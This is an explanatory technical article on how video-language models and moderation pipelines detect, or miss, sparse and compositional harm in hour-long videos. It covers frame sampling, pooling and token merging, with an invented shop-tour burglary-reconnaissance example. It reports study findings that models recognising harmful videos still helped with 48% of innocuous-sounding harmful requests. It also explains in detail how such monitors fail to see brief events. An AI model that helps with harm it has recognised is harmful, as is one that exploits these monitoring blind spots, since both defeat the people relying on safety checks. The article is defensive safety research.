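# Detecting and refusing harm that is spread across a long video

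## How a model receives a video, and how harm can be spread over it

Harm detection in long video means automatically deciding whether a recording of many minutes or hours breaks a safety policy. When someone asks an AI system for help with such a recording, it also means deciding whether the system should help. Length makes this hard because a violation may last only a few seconds in an hour of footage, or the harm may appear only when a viewer puts together several scenes, none of which breaks the policy on its own. Many recent systems are built on a video-language model, which takes in text and video frames, sometimes with sound, and answers in text. Most safety experiments on these models use clips that last from seconds to a few minutes, so their results may not hold for an hour of footage.

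### From an hour of footage to a sequence of tokens

An hour of video at 25 frames a second contains 90,000 frames, and a video-language model normally receives a small fraction of them, selected by a process called frame sampling. By default, Google samples one frame per second for its Gemini models, or 3,600 for the hour, and warns developers that this rate can miss detail in fast action or quick scene changes.

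Each sampled frame then goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into numerical features. A second component, the connector, converts those features into a form that the language model accepts. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the two steps as

$$z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$$

where $x_{1:T}$ are the frames, $E_v$ is the encoder, $P$ is the connector and $z_{1:L}$ are the $L$ visual tokens that come out. A visual token is a unit of a frame in numerical form, often standing for a small patch of the picture. Many systems also cut the number of tokens along the way. They may drop some, fuse similar ones, or use pooling, which merges many features into fewer, for example by taking their mean. The language model reads whatever is left as one sequence, together with the user's question or the moderation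 policy, and writes its answer.

That sequence has a maximum length, the context window, which must also hold the instructions, any earlier dialogue and the answer. What remains is a budget $B$ for visual tokens. If a system takes $F$ frames and spends $n$ tokens on each, then

$$F \times n \le B$$

and a longer video forces a choice between more frames and more detail per frame. *Efficient Frame Selection for Long Videos at Test Time* (2026) describes a design in which the video's duration sets both numbers. The number of frames generally rises with duration, and the system shrinks each frame to fit by averaging square blocks of neighbouring tokens. With blocks of two by two, four tokens become one, and a small object that had a token to itself now shares it with the wall around it.

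The table shows how many tokens a model uses for one hour of video. The Gemini rows use Google's figures. The Qwen3-VL rows use a figure from *TTF* (2026), a paper on fusing tokens, in which this open model turns 32 frames of 448 by 448 pixels into 8,192 visual tokens.

| Setting | Frames from one hour | Gap between frames | Tokens per frame | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, high resolution | 3,600 | 1 s | 258 | 928,800 |
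| Gemini, low resolution | 3,600 | 1 s | 66 | 237,600 |
| Qwen3-VL, 256 frames | 256 | 14 s | 256 | 65,536 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 frames | 32 | 112 s | 256 | 8,192 |

In Gemini, the sound track adds 32 tokens a second, or 115,200 for an hour. At high resolution, the frames and sound together come to about 1.04 million tokens, which roughly fills a one-million-token window. Google therefore gives the limit as one hour at that setting and three hours at low resolution. Processing an hour at one frame per second is feasible for a single video, but harder to do for every upload. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) points out that a deployment can process only a limited number of tokens, which caps the number of frames however long the video runs.

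Some systems keep the frames but reduce the detail in each. Tempo, from *Small Vision-Language Models are Smart Compressors for Long Video Understanding* (2026), compresses hour-long video to between 0.5 and 16 tokens per frame, using the user's question to select what to keep. On a benchmark of videos a little over an hour long, it worked within a budget of about 8,000 visual tokens, or around two per second of footage. Google's *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 1 September 2026) announced a mode in which the model moves around the timeline itself, loading transcripts or stretches of frames as the prompt requires. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher quality on long videos.

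Both methods rely on the question to indicate where in the video to look. "Does this video break our policy?" gives much less guidance than "What does the lecturer conclude?", because the answer could be anywhere in the video and may not appear in the transcript. Google still recommends the fixed-rate mode when every frame matters.

### Sparse harm and compositional harm

A segment is a continuous stretch of a video. Sparse harm is harm visible in a short segment of an otherwise harmless video, such as ten seconds of a real beating inside an hour of street interviews. A system that receives the frames showing the harm, in enough detail, can flag it without the rest of the video.

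Compositional harm arises only when segments, or picture and sound, are taken together, each being harmless alone. Perfect recognition of every frame does not settle the matter here. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, give the idea a formal definition. They cut a video $V$ along some axis $\alpha$ into components $V_1, \dots, V_k$. The axis may be time, which yields successive scenes, or modality, which yields a picture stream and a sound stream. The function $S(X)$ equals 1 if $X$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and $\mathrm{Comp}_\alpha$ joins chosen components back together. The video shows distributed implicit harm along $\alpha$ if two conditions hold:

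$$S(V_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in \{1, \dots, k\}$$

$$S(\mathrm{Comp}_\alpha(V_{i_1}, \dots, V_{i_m})) = 1 \quad \text{for some distinct } i_1, \dots, i_m \text{ with } m \ge 2$$

Each component passes when judged alone, but at least one way of combining two or more of them fails. Over time, the scenes may convey harm through analogy, contrast, a story that builds, or a hint at something off screen.

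For long video, the phrase "at least one way" covers more combinations of scenes than any system can judge. An hour cut into ten-second scenes has 360 components, which form 64,620 pairs and 7,711,320 triples. A system therefore has to predict which scenes belong together before it can check whether they are harmful in combination.

The definition also leaves open whether the video as a whole is harmful. Scenes 1 and 2 may be unacceptable together until scene 3 adds context that makes them acceptable, and a long video has more room for such a scene. Documentaries often work this way. YouTube first checks whether a video breaks its rules, then whether educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context justifies an exception. Security footage of a violent robbery in which victims get hurt is more likely to stay up if the video explains when and where the crime happened and why somebody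 posted it. It is less likely to stay up with a laughing emoji over the picture. For the most serious subjects, such as graphic violence and hate speech, YouTube requires the context to be in the picture or sound; a title or description is not enough. Some material, such as a killer's own footage of injured victims, may stay banned whatever the context.

Cutting a video can remove the context that made it acceptable. Under YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy*, a news piece on the dangers of choking games may be acceptable, while clips from it posted out of context may not be. Adding a segment can therefore make a video more or less acceptable. A system that stops looking once it has found ten seconds of harmful footage will flag documentaries, and it can miss an explanatory scene as easily as a harmful one.

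### The shop tour

In an invented example, a person walks through a shop with a camera for an hour. The video shows the alarm keypad at 4:00, the guard's shift change at 31:00 and an unlocked back door at 52:00. Each scene lasts 10 seconds, so together they make up less than 1% of the video. Nobody breaks in, threatens anyone or mentions stealing in those scenes, and any of them could appear in ordinary footage. But a burglar could combine them to learn what protects the shop, when the guarding is weakest and which way to go in.

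Whether this is a burglary plan depends on its purpose. ProtectUK, a British police site with security advice, relays an official definition of hostile reconnaissance as deliberate observation to gather information for planning a hostile act against a particular target. The signs it lists include unusual interest in entrances, exits, cameras, security features and staff, and it adds that unpredictable patrols deny an attacker a pattern to exploit. The shop tour fits this description worryingly well, but the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is less concerned about people who film premises openly and post the result. According to its *Social Media Auditors* (2023), such filming is mostly harmless and usually reveals little, whereas hostile reconnaissance is almost always covert.

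The same 30 seconds of pictures support both readings, so the evidence that decides between them has to come from elsewhere in the hour. The tour becomes a burglary plan if the narrator says that the back door stays open while the guards change over and invites viewers to help themselves to the stock. That version would fall under YouTube's ban on instructional theft videos posted with the express intent to steal physical goods. The tour is innocent if the owner is showing the premises to a buyer or training new staff, or if a security consultant returns to the door at 55:00, locks it and explains the mistake.

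If the hour contains no such evidence, the pictures can't show whether the video is a plan or an innocent tour. A moderator limited to "harmful" and "harmless" will then give both the same label and get one of them wrong. A better option is to let the system send the video to a human reviewer, with the three times marked.

### Judging the video and helping the person

A moderator is a model or pipeline that takes a video and a policy and decides whether the video breaks the policy. In a typical prompt, from the video-screening paper *SafeLens* (2026), the model must first describe the video and then check it against six categories, such as sexual content or threats and violence. The prompt includes examples of what to block and what to allow. Under sexual content, for instance, the model should block pornography but allow breastfeeding, art and gymnastics.

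An assistant has to decide whether to help a person who supplies a video and wants something done with it. Refusing means declining to give help that would be harmful. A moderator and an assistant can rightly make different decisions about the same video. Suppose the shop's owner made the tour for a buyer and posted it in good faith. A moderator should leave it up. But if a stranger then gives the same file to an assistant and asks when the back entrance is unguarded, the assistant should refuse. NPSA notes that a person openly filming premises may mean no harm, yet hostile people can still watch the footage.

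Conversely, a video may plainly break a platform's rules while the person supplying it is a victim who needs a summary for the police. A blanket refusal would fail that person. An assistant can use a moderator's label as evidence about the video, but the label doesn't describe what the user is asking for.

### Where harm gets through

A system can lose the harm at four points. It can fail to sample the evidence, lose it in merging, process the pieces without connecting them, or recognize the harm without acting on it. These failures look alike from outside because each can end in a "harmless" label or a helpful answer, but they need different fixes. Some evidence suggests that no single fault dominates on long video in general. In *EgoMemReason* (2026), a benchmark of long first-person recordings of everyday life, errors split almost evenly among faulty reasoning, missed visual evidence and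 misread details. Its questions had nothing to do with harm, so the proportions may differ for safety.

**The evidence is never sampled.** With 256 frames sampled over the hour, neighbouring frames are 14 seconds apart, and the 10-second keypad scene can fall entirely between two of them. Later stages of the pipeline can't recover the scene because, as Wu and colleagues note, no encoder can recover an event from a frame it never received.

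**The evidence is lost in merging.** The model's input includes the frame with the keypad, but the steps that save tokens obscure it. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* identifies eight models that encode every two frames into one grid of tokens, in effect adding the two pictures together. This does little damage when the frames are a fraction of a second apart, but at 14 seconds apart it can superimpose the keypad on a shelf of shoes. Encoding the frames separately raised accuracy on such thinly sampled videos by 2.4 to 3.8 points for three of these models, but used twice as many tokens. Merging can also destroy the order of frames, provably so for some methods, so a model may be unable to tell whether someone unlocked a door and then locked it or did the reverse.

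**The model sees the evidence but does not connect it.** It could describe the keypad, the guards and the door correctly if asked about each one. Wang and colleagues found that even the best of more than 30 models caught fewer than 45% of their compositional cases, and that going from 8 frames to 64 changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points in the three models they tried. Their videos are short, so a few frames already cover every scene. The result is therefore good evidence that models have a separate difficulty connecting scenes, but it is not evidence that 64 frames would be enough for an hour-long video.

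**The model identifies the evidence but does not act on it.** This failure is clearest in assistants. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on harmful videos. The models labelled the content of the videos with more than 81% accuracy, yet when the accompanying question sounded harmless, they gave harmful answers to an average of 48% of the harmful test requests. In the shop tour example, an assistant with this failure would correctly list the alarm, the shift change and the open door, and then work out the best time to arrive.

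## Choosing frames so that brief events are seen

A system that samples a video at even intervals will miss some brief events, and the odds depend on two lengths of time. Let $D$ be the gap between sampled frames and $d$ the length of the event. If the event is equally likely to start at any point in the gap, the chance that at least one frame lands in it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

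With 64 frames from an hour of video, $D$ is 56.25 seconds, so the model receives a 10-second event with probability 10/56.25, or about 0.18. The shop tour has three scenes of that length, and the burglary plan needs all of them. If their positions are independent, the chance that the model receives all three is about 0.006. In 56% of cases it receives none, and in another 36% it receives one, which looks harmless on its own.

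The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of frames. The last column assumes 70 visual tokens per frame, the default for video in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models according to Google's *Media resolution* guide.

| Frames from one hour | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a 10 s scene | Chance of catching all three shop scenes | Chance of catching a 2 s event | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
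| 64 | 56.25 s | 0.18 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 4,480 |
| 256 | 14.1 s | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 17,920 |
| 960 | 3.75 s | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 67,200 |
| 3,600 | 1 s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 252,000 |

Sampling 360 frames, one every 10 seconds, guarantees a frame from any 10-second scene, but one frame may not be enough. A still of the guards changing shift could look like two people chatting, and the model might need another frame to tell that one of them is leaving. An event gets $d/D$ frames on average, so a 10-second scene gets two or three frames when 960 are sampled, but at most one when 256 are sampled.

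These odds apply across many possible videos. For one video and one fixed pattern of frames, the outcome is always the same. For example, a system that takes the middle frame from each of 64 equal parts of the shop tour will catch the back door at 52:02 but miss the keypad and the shift change every time it runs. Starting the pattern at a random point would give each run a new chance to catch each event.

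### Fixed counts, fixed rates and caps

A fixed-count sampler takes the same number of frames from every video, so the cost stays constant and the gaps grow with the video's length. A fixed-rate sampler takes $r$ frames per second, so the gaps stay constant and the cost grows. Many systems that advertise a rate also have a cap. Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Video*, a study of how researchers test video models, write the number of frames from a video of $T$ seconds as

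$$\min(\lfloor rT \rfloor, N_{\max})$$

Once a video is long enough to reach the cap $N_{\max}$, the system spreads $N_{\max}$ frames evenly across it. A sampler set to one frame per second with a cap of 128 therefore takes one frame every 28 seconds from an hour of footage. Anyone judging a system needs to know the cap as well as the rate.

Default sampling rates vary a lot between commercial models. Gemini takes one frame per second by default, but developers can change this. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite also takes one frame per second from videos of up to 16 minutes, but only 960 frames from anything longer, according to the *Multimodal understanding* guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For an hour-long video, that is one frame every 3.75 seconds. AWS recommends staying under 16 minutes if the video has a lot of motion. However, its token table lists 2,700 frames for a 45-minute video, which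 contradicts the cap. A developer could check whether the cap applies by testing an hour-long video. At about 288 tokens per frame, it should use about 276,000 tokens with the cap and just over a million without it.

Alibaba's hosted Qwen models sample two frames per second by default, or 7,200 from an hour of video. If the total exceeds a maximum, they keep an evenly spaced subset. Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* guide allows rates from 0.1 to 10 frames per second and suggests a lower rate for long or static videos. At the lowest rate, the frames are 10 seconds apart, just close enough to catch each shop scene once.

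With open models, frame sampling depends on the software around the model and on whoever configures it. Jahagirdar and colleagues collected published scores for one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that scores on the same benchmark differed by up to 19.5 points. Many of the papers claimed improvements of only 2 to 5 points. In their own tests, Jahagirdar and colleagues found that the number and choice of frames were among the things that affected the score most. They also found that a widely used testing program let users set a maximum frame count but did not enforce it. A gain of a few points from a new selection method is therefore weak evidence that the method is better, unless the old and new methods were run under the same settings.

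At Gemini's default resolution, the frames from an hour of video sampled at one frame per second use 252,000 tokens, 56 times as many as 64 frames would. The sound uses 25 tokens per second, which adds 90,000 for a total of 342,000. High resolution, which Google recommends for dense text and small details, uses 280 tokens per frame and brings the total to about 1.1 million. These counts differ slightly from those in the previous section's table, which come from Google's *Video understanding* guide, so a developer working close to the limit should count the tokens for a real file.

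### How much more frames help

Video models can fail to report brief harm that people would easily notice. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) found that five earlier models usually left visible harmful content out of their answers. However, the best measurements of the effect of frame count come from tests using ordinary questions about long videos.

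Jahagirdar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 4 and 128 evenly spaced frames. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 65.5% on Video-MME, a common benchmark, and from 24.8% to 40.8% on their own set of 1,000 questions. The second result better shows how much the model learns from the pictures, because they had removed questions that at least two of three models could answer from black frames. But only 175 of their 791 videos run longer than 20 minutes. On two benchmarks of short clips, going beyond 64 frames either didn't help or lowered the score.

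*VideoDispatch* (Xu, Ghosh and Liu, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on LVBench, which has 1,549 questions about 103 videos averaging 68 minutes. The model answered 51.6% correctly with 256 evenly spaced frames, 55.0% with 400 and 57.5% with 650. Accuracy was still rising at 650 frames, when the frames were about six seconds apart.

These results support taking more frames from long videos, but they probably understate the benefit for sparse harm. Many benchmark questions concern something that stays on screen for a while or recurs, whereas a ten-second beating may appear only once in an hour-long video. For compositional harm, more frames are necessary but not enough, since extra frames barely improved accuracy in Wang and colleagues' short-video test.

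### Frames where the picture changes

Scene-change selection is meant to avoid filling the frame budget with near-identical frames. It starts with a large set of candidate frames, often one per second, and turns each into numerical features. It then measures how much neighbouring frames differ and keeps those with the largest changes, or takes a few frames from each scene between changes. *Swift Sampling* (2026) compares several related methods, including one that ranks frames by the size of their data packets in the compressed video file. Packet size can indicate change with little computation because some compressed frames store only what differs from other frames.

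None of this uses the language model's tokens, but scanning the candidates takes time. *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026) combines boundary detection with a score for how well each frame matches a text, and the scoring took 79% of the preparation time. Scanning one frame every four seconds in long videos, and one every two seconds in medium ones, cut the scoring time from 19.4 to 5.8 seconds without reducing accuracy on general questions. Scanning less often is riskier for safety, because half of all two-second events fall between candidates that are four seconds apart.

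Scene-change selection should work well on the beating in an hour of street interviews, if the beating looks very different from the footage around it. It is less suited to the shop tour, which is one continuous walk with no cut at the keypad or the back door. A sudden turn of the camera could produce a larger change than the keypad or the door does. Someone calmly giving dangerous instructions to a fixed camera also produces almost no visual change. A selector that simply keeps the largest changes can use most of the frames allotted to the hour on a minute of quick cuts.

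The measured gains are modest. *KFS-Bench* (2025) tested a related method, which groups similar-looking frames and samples from the groups. The method generally beat even spacing, by up to 1.3% on Video-MME and 2.6% on LongVideoBench, another long-video benchmark. Every selection method in that study tended to have a smaller advantage when the budget rose from 32 frames to 64. In the wavelet paper, selection also helped most with only 8 or 16 frames.

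### Frames that match the question

Question-guided selection usually relies on a network such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into vectors that are close together when the two match. For each candidate frame $x_i$ and question $q$, the selector computes

$$s_i = \frac{f(x_i) \cdot g(q)}{\lVert f(x_i) \rVert \, \lVert g(q) \rVert}$$

where $f$ produces the picture's vector and $g$ the text's. It passes the highest-scoring frames to the video-language model. Only those frames cost visual tokens, although CLIP has to process every candidate.

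Choosing frames by how well they match the user's question works when the question describes what the frame should show. For "What colour is the keypad?", a frame with a keypad gets a high score. "Summarize this video" doesn't favour harmful frames, so the selector may choose typical views of the shop and could be less likely to catch the keypad than even spacing would be. *Elephant in the Fridge* (2026) criticizes even spacing for ignoring the question and taking frames from irrelevant parts of the video, but ignoring the question is an advantage for a safety check.

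A moderator can replace the user's question with searches based on its policy, such as "a person hitting another person" or "a person holding a gun". An assistant also needs its own searches, because a user can ask a harmless-sounding question about a harmful video. But these searches find only what somebody thought to describe, and few policies would include a search for alarm keypads. Searching for a long list of ordinary objects would return many harmless frames.

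Scoring frames one at a time also ignores how they fit together. *MarKey* (2026) points out that the frames with the highest individual scores don't necessarily form the most useful set, since they may all show the same thing. Its method balances relevance against coverage and repetition. *FrameScout* (2026) builds a representation of each frame that includes information from the rest of the video, then trains the selector to match those representations to the question. Either idea could help keep the unlocked door as well as the keypad, but only if the question or policy makes both relevant.

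Question-guided selection doesn't always beat even spacing on ordinary tasks either. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models understand space and movement in video, found no improvement from Adaptive Keyframe Sampling with 50 frames per video, although the method had done well on Video-MME and LongVideoBench. Evenly spaced frames clearly beat frames from one continuous stretch, so broad coverage did matter.

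*VideoDispatch* compares the two approaches more directly on hour-long video. When Xu and colleagues added the 80 frames that best matched the question to 256 evenly spaced low-resolution frames, GPT-6-Luna scored 55.0% on LVBench. It got the same score from 400 evenly spaced frames, using almost exactly the same number of tokens. The questions in that test gave the selector something to look for, so with a neutral question there is even less reason to prefer a single round of question-guided selection to more evenly spaced frames.

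### A coarse pass, then a closer look

A system can also vary the detail from frame to frame. *Elephant in the Fridge* fits 848 frames into the memory that 128 full-resolution frames would use. The mix appears to be 16 full frames, 320 reduced to a quarter of their tokens and 512 reduced to a sixteenth, which together use as many tokens as 128 full frames. Spread evenly over an hour, 848 frames would be 4.2 seconds apart, compared with 28 seconds for 128 frames. The reduced frames might show that someone is standing at a wall panel but not that the panel is an alarm.

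Two-pass systems deal with this by returning to the places that look interesting. In *VideoDispatch*, a first agent receives 256 low-resolution frames from the whole video, writes notes and a provisional answer, and assigns up to three searches to other agents. Each search agent can look for frames that match a description, using a CLIP index with one frame per second, or load more frames from a chosen stretch. It may view up to 24 larger frames before it reports back with timestamped evidence. The first agent then answers from its notes, the reports and a few frames it kept. The process uses at most 328 different frames, however long the video is.

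With about 46,000 input tokens per question, this method scored 59.7% on LVBench, 4.7 points more than evenly spaced frames with the same number of tokens. The first pass alone scored 52.4%, so the closer look added 7.3 points. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, the closer look raised the score from 60.9% to 71.5%. On the long videos of Video-MME, where most questions concern the video as a whole, it changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points with any of the three models tested. These results are encouraging for detecting sparse harm, which also depends on local detail, but the agents in these tests knew from the question what to look for.

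A moderator with a general policy question could miss the keypad at two stages. By the coverage formula, the first pass has a 71% chance of including it. If it doesn't, the keypad is still in the one-frame-per-second index, but an agent has to search for it specifically. One remedy is to assign every part of the video to a searcher, regardless of what the first pass found. Xu and colleagues tried something close to this, with three agents each searching a third of the video for the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, at 59.1%, while input tokens rose by 40%. An agent with 24 frames for 20 minutes of footage can still view only a small part of its third.

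Gemini's agentic mode follows the same principle. According to Doshi and Lučić, it can resample a promising stretch at a higher frame rate to catch changes that last less than a second. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* points out that the largest advertised token savings and quality gains come from different tests. The benchmark with the largest saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. A moderator also needs evidence of which parts the model checked. In Google's published sample response, each loading step has an identifier but no start or end time, so a moderator couldn't tell from it whether the model looked at 52:00.

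Developers can build a more predictable version with Gemini's fixed-rate mode, which lets them set the start, end and frame rate of a clip. They could scan the whole hour at one frame per second, then resubmit suspicious stretches at a higher frame rate. A 30-second clip at four frames per second and high resolution uses 33,600 visual tokens, whereas the whole hour at that setting would need about four million. The weakness is that the system only looks closely at what the first scan marks as suspicious. Checking every short clip at the higher frame rate can recover events that the scan missed, but the system must then combine hundreds of separate results.

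### What sound and transcripts add

Audio is continuous, so it can reveal an event that falls between two frames. An hour of audio takes 90,000 tokens at Gemini's rate of 25 per second, the same as 1,286 frames at the default resolution. An hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, so a transcript of it takes only roughly 12,000 tokens. If the shop tour's narrator invites a burglary, the transcript contains the invitation even if no frame shows the door. The system can also use the transcript's timestamps to choose where to take more frames.

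A transcript usually leaves out screams, breaking glass and other sounds without words, so a system should keep the audio if it has the resources to process it. Some models, such as Nova 2 Lite, don't process the sound track, and a moderator built on Nova 2 Lite would need a separate tool for speech and other sounds.

The experiments on frame selection don't show how far sound can make up for missing frames. Xu and colleagues used neither audio nor subtitles, and *KFS-Bench* left out subtitles. Sound can't help when the harm is silent, as in the original shop tour, where nobody mentions the keypad, the shift change or the door. A system can use speech to decide where to add frames, but it still needs closely spaced frames through the quiet parts of the video.

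## Combining frames without losing rare events or their order

A frame can reach the system and still have no effect on the decision, because the system has to reduce thousands of frames to one answer. It can score each frame for harm and pool the scores, or it can merge the frames' visual tokens and have a video-language model judge the result. Either approach can lose a short event, and several common methods also discard the order of events.

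### From 3,600 scores to one decision

Suppose a moderator samples the hour of street interviews at one frame per second, and an image classifier gives each frame a harm score between 0 and 1. The ten frames of the beating score 0.95 and the other 3,590 score 0.05. Their mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.95 + 3{,}590 \times 0.05}{3{,}600} = 0.0525$$

If every frame in an hour of video scores 0.05, the mean is 0.05. Ten seconds of beating would raise that mean by only about 0.0025. The means of ordinary videos probably differ by far more than this, so no threshold will reliably separate the hour with the beating from the hour without it. At a threshold of 0.5, harmful frames would have to make up half of the video, so ten seconds of beating would go undetected in any video longer than 20 seconds.

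Averaging frame scores suits topic recognition better than moderation. *YouTube-8M* (2016), a large benchmark for recognizing what videos are about, averaged the scores to dampen stray detections and to reflect how prominent a subject was in the whole video. A moderator, however, needs to catch a beating even if it takes up little of an hour-long video.

Taking the maximum score does this. The hour scores 0.95, and would still do so if it were ten hours long. But one mistake is now enough to flag a harmless video. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless hours it flags is

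$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3600} \approx 0.97$$

To bring that down to 5%, the classifier could afford only about one error in 70,000 frames.

Real errors aren't independent, which lowers the figure. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that mistakes a toy gun for a real one at 12:00 will probably do so again at 12:01. At an error rate of 0.1%, a harmless hour contains 3.6 wrongly flagged frames on average. If these arrive in runs of 30, there are only 0.12 runs per hour, and about 11% of harmless hours contain one. The per-frame error rate therefore doesn't determine the share of harmless hours flagged, which a developer has to measure on whole harmless videos. In the experiments of *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (2026), a pooled score missed harmful inputs once harmless frames surrounded the evidence. Taking the maximum over frames caught 99–100% of those inputs, but it also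 flagged 4% of ordinary harmless inputs and up to 30% of a small, deliberately difficult set.

Top-k pooling is a compromise that averages only the $k$ highest scores. With $k = 10$, the beating still scores 0.95, while a single false alarm at 0.95 produces only 0.14. But $k$ sets a minimum length for the events the system can detect. A two-second assault has only two high-scoring frames, so its top-10 score is 0.23. Top-k pooling also doesn't account for where the frames are, so ten false alarms scattered over the hour score the same as ten in a row.

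Harm usually lasts for several neighbouring frames, so a moderator can use this to filter out isolated false alarms. *Faster, Lighter, More Accurate* (2023) describes a moderation system that takes a majority vote over three consecutive frames as part of its check. If errors are independent, two false alarms fall within the same three frames in only 0.7% of harmless hours, whereas 97% contain at least one false alarm. But correlation between errors, which helped the maximum, makes the vote less effective. In the toy-gun example, a run of 30 errors still produces a majority, so the vote leaves the 11% unchanged.

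The order of averaging and taking the maximum also matters. Averaging within short windows and then taking the maximum gives the beating a score of 0.95. *Selecting Relevant Web Trained Concepts for Automated Event Retrieval* (2015) instead took the maximum within each part of the video and then averaged over the parts, at several scales. If the video is divided into sixty one-minute parts and the beating falls within one of them, that average is 0.065.

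### Weights that the system learns

Attention pooling lets the system learn which frames to emphasize. Each frame $x_i$ gets a learned relevance $w(x_i)$, and the pooled score is

$$S = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{w(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{w(x_j)}}$$

where $s_i$ is the frame's harm score. Many systems apply the same weights to features instead of scores. The weights always add up to 1, which causes trouble as the video gets longer. Suppose training has taught the system to give a harmful frame 50 times the weight of a harmless one. In a one-minute clip with ten harmful frames, those ten get 91% of the total weight, and the clip scores 0.87. In the hour, the same ten frames get 12% of the weight and the score falls to 0.16. The system would need a ratio of 359 to reach 0.5.

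The table compares the rules on the hour with the beating and on an hour with one false alarm. An hour with neither scores 0.05 under every rule. The linear softmax weights each frame by its own score. It is one of the five rules in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), a study of sound detection.

| Pooling rule | Ten harmful frames in a row | One false alarm at 0.95 |
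|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Linear softmax | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| Attention, 50 times the weight | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mean of the top 10 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Highest three-frame average | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Pooling also affects what a classifier can learn from videos with only one label for the whole recording. With max pooling, training corrects only the highest-scoring frame, so the classifier may overlook other occurrences of the same event. Attention spreads the correction over more frames, but it has to learn which frames matter. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared attention with a plain mean for detecting harmful text from a language model's internal activity. When harmful examples were rare, attention did consistently worse than the mean, and in one test it lagged most on long answers. The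 suggested explanation is that when evidence is rare, training does little to make the pooling rule find it. Balancing the two classes in training narrowed the gap on long answers but did not close it.

Google DeepMind had a related problem with its monitors for cyberattack requests to Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention pooling flagged too many harmless long inputs. The researchers replaced its weighted average with either a hard maximum or the highest weighted average from any ten-token window. Although trained only on short inputs, the hard maximum generalized better to long ones than older designs such as the mean. Averaging dilutes a rare signal across video frames just as it does across tokens, but these results come from text, and the size of the improvement may not carry over to video.

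### What merging visual tokens removes

A video-language model doesn't usually produce a harm score for each frame, but it still pools information when it reduces the number of visual tokens. Pruning deletes tokens, while merging replaces several similar tokens with their average, which preserves some information from each. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Token Merging, in which the encoder matches similar tokens and fuses the closest pairs.

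Merging tokens within a frame loses small details, and merging them across frames can also lose changes over time. In *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way of merging across frames. Their method groups tokens from all the frames by appearance and position, replaces each group with its mean, and gives the merged token the position of the group's earliest member. If a door looks almost the same locked at 10:00 and unlocked at 52:00, a group could include both, and the model would receive one token that averages the two states and is placed at 10:00. Including position in the grouping makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

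On ordinary benchmarks, this merging lowers scores surprisingly little. Three open models kept between 94.8% and 97.9% of their average score with 10% of the tokens, and between 84.3% and 88.2% with 1%. For one of the models, which takes 32 frames at 196 tokens each, 1% is about two tokens per frame. Two tokens seem too few to preserve a detail like an alarm keypad, so the scores probably held up because many of the questions don't need that much detail.

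An average score can hide a large loss in one skill. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) tested an older model on still images and kept a random third of the visual tokens. The average score fell only from 53.2 to 52.3, but the score for reading text in images fell by 18%. A moderator that has to read a threat on a sign or a message on a phone should therefore be tested separately on that skill.

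Brief events in long videos also seem easy to lose when tokens are compressed. *FLoC* (2025) examined four questions whose answers lay in a few frames out of hundreds. Competing methods that kept one thirty-second of the tokens lost the necessary details. These examples are weak evidence because they were chosen to illustrate a new method, but broader tests also show losses. In *KeyRec* (2026), the larger of two small Gemma 4 models answered 20.1% of the Video-MME-v2 benchmark's questions correctly with all the tokens from 64 frames, and between 14.3% and 17.6% with four compression methods.

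Whether a system averages over space or over time matters for detecting harm that depends on change. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by training models to tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. In both cases, the language model received 256 tokens per clip. Keeping all 16 time steps and reducing each to a 4-by-4 grid gave 92.0% accuracy, while keeping four time steps with an 8-by-8 grid for each gave 78.8%. A Q-Former, a common connector that summarizes the video using a fixed set of learned queries, stayed near chance.

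With 1,024 tokens, the gap between the two grids narrowed, with scores of 95.1% and 91.8%, so the choice matters less when the token budget is large. The clips were short and the task needed little fine detail, but a moderator looking for the keypad also needs detail. Keeping time intact would therefore suit the first pass of a two-pass system, since the second pass can restore the detail.

### What a fixed-size memory forgets

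Some systems read a video in order and answer questions from a stored memory instead of reopening the file each time. *Memryoshka* (2026) reports that the full-precision visual features of one hour of video, at one frame per second, take up about 6.6 GB, compared with 7.2 MB in its compressed memory. To shrink the features about 900-fold, the system has to drop information before anyone knows what will matter.

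One common rule is to merge the most similar footage. When the long-term memory in *StreamFlow* (2026) is full, the system merges the two most similar neighbouring segments. This is a reasonable way to shorten 20 minutes of empty corridor, but it is riskier when two segments differ only by a small object, such as a key left in the back door.

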